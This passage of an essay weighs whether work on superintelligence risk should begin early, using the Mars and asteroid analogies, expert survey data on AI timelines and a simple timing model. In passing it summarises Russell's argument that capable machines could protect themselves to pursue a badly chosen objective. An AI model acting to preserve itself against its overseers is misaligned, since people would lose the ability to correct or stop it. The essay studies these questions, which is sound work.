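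Harris's argument assumes that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. If all three assumptions hold, superintelligence will come sooner or later, and Harris stressed that this is true whatever the rate of progress. He said twice that nobody has any idea how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely. He concluded that referring to the time horizon is "a total non sequitur", meaning that it has no bearing on whether to worry.

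He also thought fifty years was a short time. He showed the audience a picture of fifty years in months and marked on it how long the iPhone had existed and how long *The Simpsons* had been on television, which was already more than half of the fifty years.

Harris is right that "it is fifty years away" does not imply "nobody need work on it yet", but he goes too far in calling the inference a "total non sequitur". If nobody knows how long the safe conditions take to create, each extra decade still makes it more likely that there will be enough time, and researchers who start later will know more about the machines. The date is therefore relevant, though not sufficient by itself. Harris's own conclusion also needs another premise, because not knowing how long the work will take is a reason to start now only if there is something useful to start on.

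Harris said he had no solution apart from recommending that more people think about the problem. He wanted something like a Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI in line with human interests. The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project already knew that neutrons split uranium and had measured the energy released. Harris did not say what comparable knowledge researchers on his project would have started with in 2016.

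### How much is AI like an asteroid?

Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will hit Earth because gravity governs its path, and they understand gravity well enough to predict eclipses centuries ahead. No one can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence. This weakens Russell's comparison, since the danger may be much more than fifty years away or may never come. But the uncertainty ought to worry Ng too, because superintelligence may also arrive sooner, whereas people preparing for an asteroid due in 2069 know how long they have.

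In his talks and in Scientific American, Russell used an episode from 1933 to show the danger of trusting a prediction that something is far off. On 11 September, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the neutron chain reaction, the process that drives reactors and atomic bombs. The episode shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it is weaker evidence that a danger can arrive overnight. Szilard did not know of an element that would sustain the reaction. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that neutrons split uranium until the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea. The episode is also a single case, picked because the expert was wrong in the direction that supports Russell's argument, and plenty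 of technologies have come much later than experts promised.

The asteroid comparison is weakest on the question of harm. Everyone agrees that a large asteroid would do damage if it hit, but people disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, as the dispute between LeCun and Russell shows. The comparison assumes that it would be. It should move a listener who already believes this and is putting the matter off because it is far off, but it has no force against someone who thinks there is no danger.

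A sceptic can reply to the story of the alien message that nobody has sighted any aliens. If an astronomer gives the coordinates of a fleet and the telescope shows only meteors, people would be wrong to go on paying for a laser to shoot down spaceships when the money could buy mosquito nets. This is a fair criticism of the story, which begins with a message that settles whether the aliens exist, but it does less damage to the case about AI. Russell infers the danger from what companies and universities say they are trying to build, and everyone can watch their progress. Some sceptics decline to put any probability on human-level AI within fifty years because they think nobody could know such a thing. That is a good reason for distrusting forecasts, but not for treating the chance as negligible.

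Engineers know in outline how to deflect an asteroid, and they can show by calculation that an early push works better than a late one. Suppose a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second. If we ignore the way orbits amplify such changes, the asteroid will be about 3,000 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been after ten years, and about 16,000 kilometres after fifty. The Earth is less than 13,000 kilometres across, so a push that would prevent a collision if made fifty years ahead might be useless in 2068.

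Nobody in 2015 could make calculations like these for superintelligence, which supports Ng's position. But Russell's reason for hurrying was that nobody can say in advance how much time is needed, and this is truer of AI than of his asteroid. Space agencies have built and flown many spacecraft and can estimate how long another will take. No one has ever aligned a superintelligence, so it is dangerous to assume the work will go quickly once it starts.

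The last big difference from the asteroid is that people are building AI, so they can choose a different design, slow down or stop. Russell pointed to the Asilomar meeting of 1975, at which biologists agreed to restrict their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and in later talks he added that people do not genetically engineer humans. That restraint was real, but it proved incomplete in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a court sent him to prison.

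Harris borrowed Russell's alien analogy but disagreed with him here. He told his audience that the train had left the station and there was "no brake to pull". If he is right, AI is more like an asteroid than Russell thinks, and people can only prepare for the impact.

Because people are building AI, Russell also has an argument for starting early that he could not make about an asteroid. He wrote on his slides that commercial and military momentum will only increase, that a research community needs time to develop standards and concepts, and that global regulation, if the world needs it, takes longer still. Acting before that momentum builds is the social equivalent of pushing an asteroid early. But the comparison is also weaker because people want what AI can provide. Nobody loses anything when an asteroid misses, so an emergency project to deflect one would have no opponents with something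 to lose. Stopping AI would mean giving up cures and conveniences, and Russell himself says he aims to let the research continue safely.

### A one-in-ten asteroid

Martin Rees, a cosmologist who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal, used a version of the asteroid comparison in which the collision is uncertain. He was writing about climate change in his 2018 book *On the Future*, which he discussed with Ariel Conn on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. As Conn summarised the passage, if people heard that there was a 10% chance of an asteroid strike in 2100, they would act now rather than wait for better technology.

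The 10% chance makes this a better comparison for AI than Russell's, although Rees did not offer it as one and worries more about biotechnology than AI. A sceptic has to concede only that the disaster might come, not that it will, and then say how small the chance would have to be before he ignored it.

Conn doubted the prediction. She said she must be very cynical, because postponing the problem to some future generation was "exactly what we would do". Rees conceded at once, "We might not even in that case." He explained that he had chosen the asteroid as a contrast to climate change. People can picture a sudden impact, and it would be clear what to try. The worst effects of a warming climate are decades away, uncertain and spread over the whole world, while politicians attend to what is urgent and local. In nearly all these respects, AI in 2015 was more like climate change than the asteroid.

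Some evidence supports Conn's view. In 2005 the United States Congress told NASA to find, within fifteen years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, which are big enough to devastate a region. When the deadline came, astronomers had found fewer than half. Governments had done some work on the problem but had not paid for the telescopes that would have let astronomers meet the target. This does not refute Russell's argument, which depends on what people ought to do. If people would be slow to act on an asteroid, their lack of urgency about AI is poor evidence that AI is safe.

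Rees also considered how much the future should count, which Russell's story leaves out. Economists commonly discount later costs and benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 5%, a harm fifty years from now counts for less than a tenth of the same harm today, and when Rees was speaking, a harm in 2100 would have counted for less than a fiftieth. Someone who discounts this way can accept everything Russell says about lead times and still prefer to spend the money on people who are poor today. Rees rejects such a rate for these dangers because it discriminates by date of birth, and he would rather pay what he calls an insurance premium now. The choice of rate may matter less than usual for a risk of extinction, since a tenth of that loss is still enormous.

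### What agencies do about real asteroids

Two international groups, set up on a recommendation to the United Nations in 2013, share responsibility for dealing with dangerous asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network collects observations and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of space agencies, considers what to do in space. The groups have agreed thresholds for deciding when to act, which neither Russell nor Rees described.

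| Recommended step | Possible impact within | Chance of impact | Size of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | No limit | Over 1% | Over 10 metres |
| Prepare on the ground | 20 years | Over 10% | Over 20 metres |
| Start planning space missions | 50 years | Over 1% | Over 50 metres |

Astronomers used the system in early 2025 for an asteroid called 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile had detected on 27 December 2024. The network issued a warning on 29 January, after the estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. Astronomers could judge its size only from its brightness, which suggested it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to wreck a city. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest it had ever given for an object that large. The estimate fell to 0.28% two days later and to 0.004% by 24 February,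 and NASA concluded that the asteroid posed no significant threat.

When an asteroid is going to narrowly miss the Earth, the estimated probability of impact should be expected to rise and then collapse. Early observations leave a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth covers a small part of it. As more observations shorten the stretch, the Earth fills a larger share of what remains, so the probability rises even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. It drops towards zero only when the stretch has become short enough to exclude the Earth. Somebody who saw only the first seven weeks of estimates might have thought the danger was growing.

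When the chance of impact stood at 3.1%, the agencies pointed more telescopes at the asteroid, arranged time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its size, and put off decisions about a mission until the new data came in. They did not launch Russell's worldwide emergency project. They could wait because they had almost eight years and knew the uncertainty would shrink.

They could also draw on a test that NASA had carried out when it knew of no asteroid that threatened Earth. On 26 September 2022 the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which cost about $325 million, crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless body about 160 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. Before the crash, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. Astronomers measured a change of 32 minutes, which later analysis raised to 33.

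The size of the result shows that the physics of deflection was less settled than Russell's story requires. Everyone could calculate the momentum that the spacecraft would deliver, but nobody knew how much rubble the crash would throw backwards or how much that recoil would add to the push. The recoil multiplied the push several times over. Engineers learned this years before they needed it because they had a harmless asteroid, Dimorphos, to practise on. Ng could say that he had no equivalent, and we can't tell from a story about asteroids whether the AI systems of 2015 could have served as one.

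Russell's asteroid, large and certain to hit in fifty years, falls just within the agencies' time limit for planning a mission, and they would start planning even if the chance of impact were only 1%. A danger hundreds of years away, the distance Ng has in mind, falls outside that limit. NASA gives the asteroid Bennu, which is about half a kilometre wide, a one in 2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in September 2182. Nobody is preparing to deflect it, but NASA did send a spacecraft there, mainly to bring back a sample, and used the visit to measure the orbit more precisely. So for asteroids, contrary to Harris, the date does affect what people should do. But some work is worth doing even when the date is centuries away, which the Mars comparison does not allow for.

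Observing first and preparing in proportion is a middle course between leaving the problem alone and declaring an emergency. It works for asteroids because each night's observations narrow the estimate of the orbit in a way that astronomers understand in advance, and because the agencies agreed on the thresholds for action before they had a particular asteroid to argue about. With AI, a new result can leave researchers less sure of when the danger will arrive, and in 2015 they had no agreed list of results that should make them do more.

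## How far off did AI researchers think it was, and did they think the work could wait?

Ng put the danger hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. In surveys between 2012 and 2016, AI researchers typically expected human-level AI within this century, though changing a question's wording could shift their answers by decades. The researchers were closer to Ng on whether the work could wait.

### The dates researchers gave

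Critics of Ng could already cite one survey in 2015, because Bostrom had used it in *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, as they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided the phrase "human-level", which they thought provoked resistance, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist. They could name any year up to 5000 or tick "never", so the survey allowed for the view that such a machine was as far off as Ng thought.

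The 170 people who answered gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075. These respondents were not a cross-section of the field. Of the 170, 115 came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and 72 of those had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence, whose participants think the field should be trying to build general AI. The most useful group for judging Ng's estimate is the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Only 29 of them replied, and their medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

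Ng was talking about machines that might turn on people, and such machines would presumably have to be more capable than a typical professional. Müller and Bostrom also asked how long after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer among the most-cited authors was a 50% chance within 30 years. Combined with their other medians, this gives very roughly a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2100.

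Some respondents expected timescales like Ng's. Across the whole sample, the mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades later than the median, because a few people gave very distant years. Another 28 respondents said the probability would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the 90% dates look somewhat earlier than they should.

Scepticism was more common in a poll of the audience at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Müller and Bostrom published some of the results. Of 123 people, 50 thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought they never would. But simulating every aspect of intelligence is a harder standard than doing most professions, and the respondents were different, so the poll is weak evidence that opinion had shifted by 2013.

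Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed Ng's own field more systematically in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The invitation left out the subject so that people with strong views would not be more likely to respond, and 352 people (21%) took part. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

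Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three estimates to show how that person's probability rose over time, then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after 9 years (2025) and 50% after 45 years (2061). Opinions varied widely. The probability reached 50% after 30 years among respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 74 years among those who had taken theirs in North America.

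The 10% date is based on an average, which can reach 10% because a few people are very confident. Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, misread it to mean that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance within ten years. (He disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend.) AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is a fuller account of the results from the research group where Grace and Salvatier worked. It reports a median of 1% when respondents had to state the chance within ten years.

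### How much the wording mattered

Respondents gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability, though both questions ask for the same belief and should produce matching answers. AI Impacts reports that those asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%.

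Asking about jobs changed the forecasts much more. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do several occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then when they would be able to do all occupations better and more cheaply than people. For all occupations, the average estimated probability reached 10% in 2036 and 50% in 2138. The 50% date is 77 years later than the one for "every task", although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

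Ng's best support in any of these surveys comes from respondents who gave probabilities for jobs. They gave a median 3% chance that machines would be able to do all occupations within 50 years. The 50% date of 2138 is also not far from the lower end of Ng's "hundreds of years". Alexander concluded that it was hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the date, and the results support his conclusion.

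The surveys show that many of Ng's colleagues would have thought his estimate far too late, and that the field had no agreed date that anyone could safely rely on. They do not prove his estimate wrong, but they weaken the Mars comparison, which works only if the listener is sure that the problem is remote.

### "More than 25 years"

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, believed Bostrom had exaggerated the danger and had not surveyed the right people. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and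 its only question was when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it.

Eighty fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that reasoning, the 92.5% who chose more than 25 years or "never" saw nothing to worry about.

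Etzioni had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, but nothing about danger or preparation. The inference has some appeal if people can do nothing useful about events they cannot foresee. Ng had told Fusion something close to that, but the fellows had not. Etzioni's categories were also too coarse to separate Ng from his critics, since someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would tick the same box as someone who expected it in the year 3000.

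Russell, who took part in the poll, had ticked that box. In November 2016, he and Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist and one of Grace's co-authors, replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that Etzioni had taken Russell's answer as a sign that Russell saw no threat. They also pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never depended on an early date. Bostrom had written in his book that his case did not assume a big breakthrough was near, and he thought the expert surveys gave too little probability to late arrival.

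Dafoe and Russell argued that if people should ignore a catastrophic risk merely because most experts think it is more than 25 years off, they should ignore climate change too. This answers Etzioni's inference as he stated it, but not the objection that climate scientists know what needs doing and AI researchers do not.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach even 50%, so most of Etzioni's could be expected to put superintelligence that far off. Etzioni did not ask about harm, but Bostrom did. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited authors who responded to Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from only 29 people, so "more than half"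 could mean as few as 15. On average, those authors gave existential catastrophe an 8% chance, compared with 24% among people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence.

Dafoe and Russell mocked Etzioni's headline by remarking that he could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. The survey would not have adequately supported that headline either. AI Impacts lists no option for fellows who did not know, and someone could think superintelligence will probably come eventually without thinking it inevitable.

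Etzioni had also objected that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity. The promise of a technology gives people a reason to make it safe, and Bostrom himself expected enormous benefits if people could control AI.

The magazine printed a short response from Etzioni, dated 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted the apology. He was pleased that all three of them wanted to judge the risk by data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. They still differed on many details, he wrote, "but time will tell". He did not defend the disputed inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

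Two writers had already called for more research even though they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published two months before the Fusion interview, they argued that making the outcome safe would take several decades of research and coordination. Someone with their views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey but drawn the opposite conclusion from his.

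### An important problem, but not a more valuable one to work on now

Grace and colleagues had meanwhile asked about what Etzioni left out. Some of their respondents read a passage in which Russell sets consciousness aside and describes capable machines that protect themselves so they can pursue a badly chosen objective, an early version of the argument he later made in *Human Compatible*. He says that a machine optimising for some things will often push everything left out of the objective to extremes. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

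The passage doesn't mention killer robots or give a date, so it states the problem more fairly than the version Ng usually dismissed. Respondents then said whether the argument identified an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on it today compared with other problems in AI.

| Is it an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it today? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable than other AI problems | 22% |
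| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems. The same respondents answered both questions, so at least about a third must have held both opinions. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% thought the problem at least very important but did not think work on it more valuable than work on other problems.

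Part of the gap may come from the questions, which asked respondents to rate the problem's importance on its own but the value of working on it relative to the rest of AI research. Somebody who considers most problems in the field important would rank a "moderately important" one below average. In fact, 61% called the problem moderately important or less, almost the same share as the 63% who thought work on it less valuable than other AI research.

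That explanation does not cover the people who thought the problem very important. Alexander suggested that AI researchers found problems with machine goals plausible but did not see much point in working on them yet, which would put them close to Ng. They might have thought that the danger was too distant, that the methods of 2016 were too primitive to study, or that a few specialists were enough. Grace and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so the results do not show how many people held each view.

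Difficulty is another possible reason, but the answers give it little support. Only 33% thought the problem was harder than others in AI, and 26% thought it was easier. Difficulty could also be a reason for or against starting early, because work on a hard problem is likely to make less progress each year but needs to start sooner.

Only 22% of respondents called the work "much less valuable" than other AI research, which is presumably the answer they would have chosen if they thought it as useless as planning for crowded cities on Mars. The other 78% chose answers that give the work at least some value. Hardly anyone wanted the emergency project of Russell's asteroid story, since only 8% thought the work more valuable than other research.

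The researchers were more supportive of safety research when Grace and colleagues asked about it in general. About 48% wanted society to give it more priority, and about 12% wanted less. But that question covered much more than Russell's problem. Its examples included making machine-learning programs easier for people to understand and studying how the public could benefit from AI. A respondent could want more of this work and still agree with Ng about superintelligence.

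Many also shared his irritation with public debate. AI Impacts sorted 74 people's written answers about the most important misunderstandings behind worries about AI. Thirteen said people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate, seven blamed fiction, and six said people expected AI to be human-like or sentient. Two thought people overestimated how far away it was.

### The questions again in 2022 and 2023

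AI Impacts repeated the survey after AI had improved a great deal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and from 2,778 in October 2023, after the launch. The second round drew on six publication venues instead of two.

In 2023, 41% of respondents thought Russell had identified a very important problem, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. The combined 54% was up from 39% in 2016. The share who thought it harder than other AI problems rose from 33% to 57%. Respondents also considered it more urgent than in 2016, but in both later rounds they did not generally consider work on it more valuable today than work on other problems.

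Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If researchers had ranked work on AI risk no higher than other research mainly because the danger seemed distant, the earlier date might have led them to rank it higher. It did not, which is some evidence that many had other reasons. One may be that AI had already produced plenty of more immediate problems by 2023, and these competed for their attention. When respondents judged a list of worrying scenarios, 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern.

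Support for safety research in general grew much faster. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from about 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. By then, Ng's view that this kind of work can wait had become a minority opinion among respondents, at least if the work includes making present systems safer.

Grace argues in *FAQ* (2025) that the results were probably not inflated much by worried researchers being more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and 15% of those contacted took part, a rate she considers normal or high for such a survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers in industry were less likely to respond than those in universities, so the results may underrepresent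 people in Ng's position at Baidu.

### Where the estimates stand

| Answers collected | What machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2013, most-cited authors | The same | 2024 | 2050 | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | Grace and colleagues |
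| 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2036 | 2138 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | Every task | 2029 | 2060 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | Every occupation | 2050 | 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | Every task | 2027 | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |

Expected dates have moved later as well as earlier. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), newly contacted researchers put the 50% date at 2060, while people who had already answered in 2016 moved theirs from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts notes in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang's team had changed many questions, so some of that movement may come from the wording. Still, the date moved back 14 years for one group and later came forward 13 years in little more than a year, which is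 a good reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

The newest answers in the table are from October 2023, so they don't reflect later developments in AI. Forecasts made by other methods vary even more.

Some forecasters calculate a date from an explicit model. The models that Grace and colleagues list give medians of 2052 for an estimate based on biological brains, 2064 for one based on copying a human brain in software, and after 3000 for one based on research insights. The last date is on the scale Ng had in mind, so he could have cited a published forecast in support.

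Forecasters who rely on judgement instead of a model expect general AI sooner. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters, gave a median date of 2043. Grace and colleagues note that on the website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. Metaculus defines such a system by a list of tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. A machine could pass all the tests and still be unable to do many jobs.

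The Samotsvety and Metaculus medians all fall within 30 years of Ng's Fusion interview. No human has yet landed on Mars.

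## When should work on a distant and uncertain danger begin?

A short calculation can combine the arrival date and the lead time from Russell's asteroid argument with the chance that early work achieves anything, which mattered more to Ng.

Suppose that a solution takes L years of work, that people wait W years before they start, and that the danger arrives T years from now. They finish after W + L years, so they are too late if T is less than W + L. If they start today, they are too late only if T is less than L. Nobody knows T, so each of these outcomes has a probability, and the gain from starting today is roughly:

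[P(T < W + L) − P(T < L)] × p

P(T < L) is the probability that the danger arrives within L years, and p is the chance that early work helps. The part in brackets is the probability that the danger arrives after the early starters would have finished but before the late starters would have.

Ng's "hundreds of years" was a claim about T, and his doubt that work now could be productive was a claim that p is small. Doubts about the danger itself also lower p, because a solution helps nobody if capable machines would have been harmless anyway. In a 2015 LessWrong thread, *SSC Discussion*, one participant thought that most of the debate came from different expectations about dates. Another replied that sceptics more often doubted that an AI would want to hurt people.

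### An illustrative example

Suppose the work takes twenty years and people can start it either now or in twenty years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the lead time for alignment. Suppose also that the waiting time T follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution allows for some very late arrivals, and two points are enough to determine it.

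The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10% within 9 years and 50% within 45. A log-normal curve through those two points gives a 26% chance within twenty years and a 46% chance within forty. Finishing the work in forty years instead of twenty would add about 20 percentage points to the risk of being late. If early work has a 50% chance of helping, starting now reduces that risk by about 10 points.

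If the dates are closer to Ng's, say a 10% chance by year 100 and 50% by year 300, waiting raises the risk of being late from about 0.1% to 0.9%, and starting now is worth about 0.4 points.

| Years of work needed | Survey dates: risk of being late if work starts now, or in 20 years | Gain from starting now (p = 0.5) | Remote dates: risk of being late if work starts now, or in 20 years | Gain from starting now (p = 0.5) |
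|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12%, 37% | 13 points | Under 0.1%, 0.4% | 0.2 points |
| 20 | 26%, 46% | 10 points | 0.1%, 0.9% | 0.4 points |
| 40 | 46%, 59% | 6 points | 0.9%, 3.0% | 1.0 points |
| 60 | 59%, 68% | 4 points | 3.0%, 6.2% | 1.6 points |

The gain from twenty years of work is about 24 times as large with the survey dates as with the remote ones. But p can make as much difference. Someone who accepts the survey dates and puts p at 2% gets the same gain, 0.4 points, as someone who accepts the remote dates and puts p at 50%. So neither Ng nor his critics could win the argument on dates alone.

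The lead time matters less, and its effect depends on the dates, which Russell's asteroid example doesn't suggest. With the survey dates, a longer lead time makes starting now less valuable, because work that needs sixty years will probably finish late whenever it begins. Starting now becomes more valuable as the lead time grows if the remote dates are used, because only a very long project is then at much risk of running out of time.

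Even when the survey question is worded in terms of occupations, which produces later dates (10% within 20 years, 50% within 122), the gain from twenty years of work is about 6 points, more than ten times the gain with the remote dates.

Even 0.4 points would be worth a good deal if the alternative were human extinction, so remote dates do not by themselves make early work pointless. But this reasoning has a limit. A participant in the LessWrong thread imagined someone who gave human-level AI less than a 1% chance of arriving before the year 3000. The participant thought that person could reasonably ignore it, unless tiny chances of enormous harms should govern everything people do.

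The formula leaves out the cost of the work, what else the researchers could have done, and the possibility that safety research might itself speed up AI. It gives no value to a solution that is nine-tenths finished. It also assumes a fixed arrival date, although people building a dangerous machine could stop before they use it. In a working paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom (2026) finds that for many settings of his models the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He takes a "person-affecting" standpoint, which counts benefits and harms to particular people and gives no weight to merely possible future people. Such a pause would give safety researchers extra time with the finished system, although he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

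The formula's most important simplification is its assumption that people who start later need just as long and are just as likely to succeed. Better tools might shorten the work. If waiting twenty years cut the work from twenty years to ten, the late starters' risk of being late would fall from 46% to 37% using the survey dates, and the early starters would lose nearly half their advantage. If each year of waiting saved a year of work, waiting would not increase the risk of being late.

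Waiting might also raise p, because later researchers would know more. Suppose a team can make only one attempt. With the survey dates, it has a 74% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and a 54% chance if it waits, so waiting is better only if it makes the work about 1.4 times as likely to help. With the remote dates, the team will almost certainly finish in time either way, so waiting is justified if it improves the odds of success by 1%. This is the best argument for waiting that somebody who shares Ng's view of the dates can draw from the calculation. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much the additional knowledge would help later researchers.

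### What people gain by waiting

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the case for waiting in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), some months before Ng made the Mars analogy. Ord took the risk from AI seriously, but his essay contains a better argument for Ng's position than the one Ng gave.

Ord argued that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He imagined someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that some other risk was more urgent, that she had chosen the wrong part of the AI problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She couldn't have known this in advance, but she could have achieved more by working later, when she had better information.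 Ord concluded that, other things being equal, an hour of work on a risk is worth more the later it comes. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

A tenfold difference is much larger than the factor of 1.4 that justified waiting in the survey-date example. If Ord was right about the size of the effect, a researcher with one attempt should have waited even if human-level AI was likely within decades.

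But other things are not equal, and Ord described kinds of work that are worth more early on. One is changing course, since an organisation heading the wrong way loses more the longer it continues. Another is lasting self-improvement, such as education, because people who learn a skill early have longer to use it. A third is growth. Ord thought an early hour spent persuading others to join could well produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the people who are easiest to persuade have joined. He estimated that work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now as later.

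Ord was least sure about what he called serial depth. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and some research may also have to proceed in stages. Such research needs an early start, because hiring more people later cannot make up the lost time. Ord noted that the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most, so they did not show that anyone should begin decades ahead.

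Ord therefore recommended more effort on direction and growth over the next decade and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He allowed for some early research on specific risks, because a few people might have to study a risk in detail to find out whether it is credible, and a subject without any research will attract neither academics nor donors. Such research is useful mainly for what it makes possible later. Ord's position is weaker than Russell's call for an emergency project, but it still contradicts Ng's view that early work is "not productive", since building a field is also work.

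Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made a stronger case for delay. In an interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* (2019), he said that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk. He argued that people will know more later and that resources used now will not be available then, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to use them now. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and doubted that people had to coordinate anything big in advance. Hanson has also observed, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that people in 1500 could do little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century.

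The year 1500 is a better comparison than Mars here because the twentieth century has happened, so we can check what would have helped. Nobody in 1500 could have designed a safeguard for a nuclear reactor. But Hanson's example has a gap of four centuries, and the case for waiting is much weaker over forty years, as the table shows. It is weaker still if people in 1500 could have worked on something of general use. The mathematics of probability, for instance, could be developed before reactors existed, and engineers now use it to assess them.

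### Why a small start can be right when a large one is wrong

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's in Oxford, found a reason for early research that Ord had missed, as Ord acknowledged in a note added to his essay. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) starts from the premise that nobody knows how hard the problem is. It might take a hundred years of one researcher's time, or a hundred thousand. Given this uncertainty, he argued, each doubling of the total effort should add roughly the same amount to the chance of success. So if a problem will receive 100 researcher-years before the deadline, one extra year would add ten times as much to the chance of success as it would if the total were 1,000.

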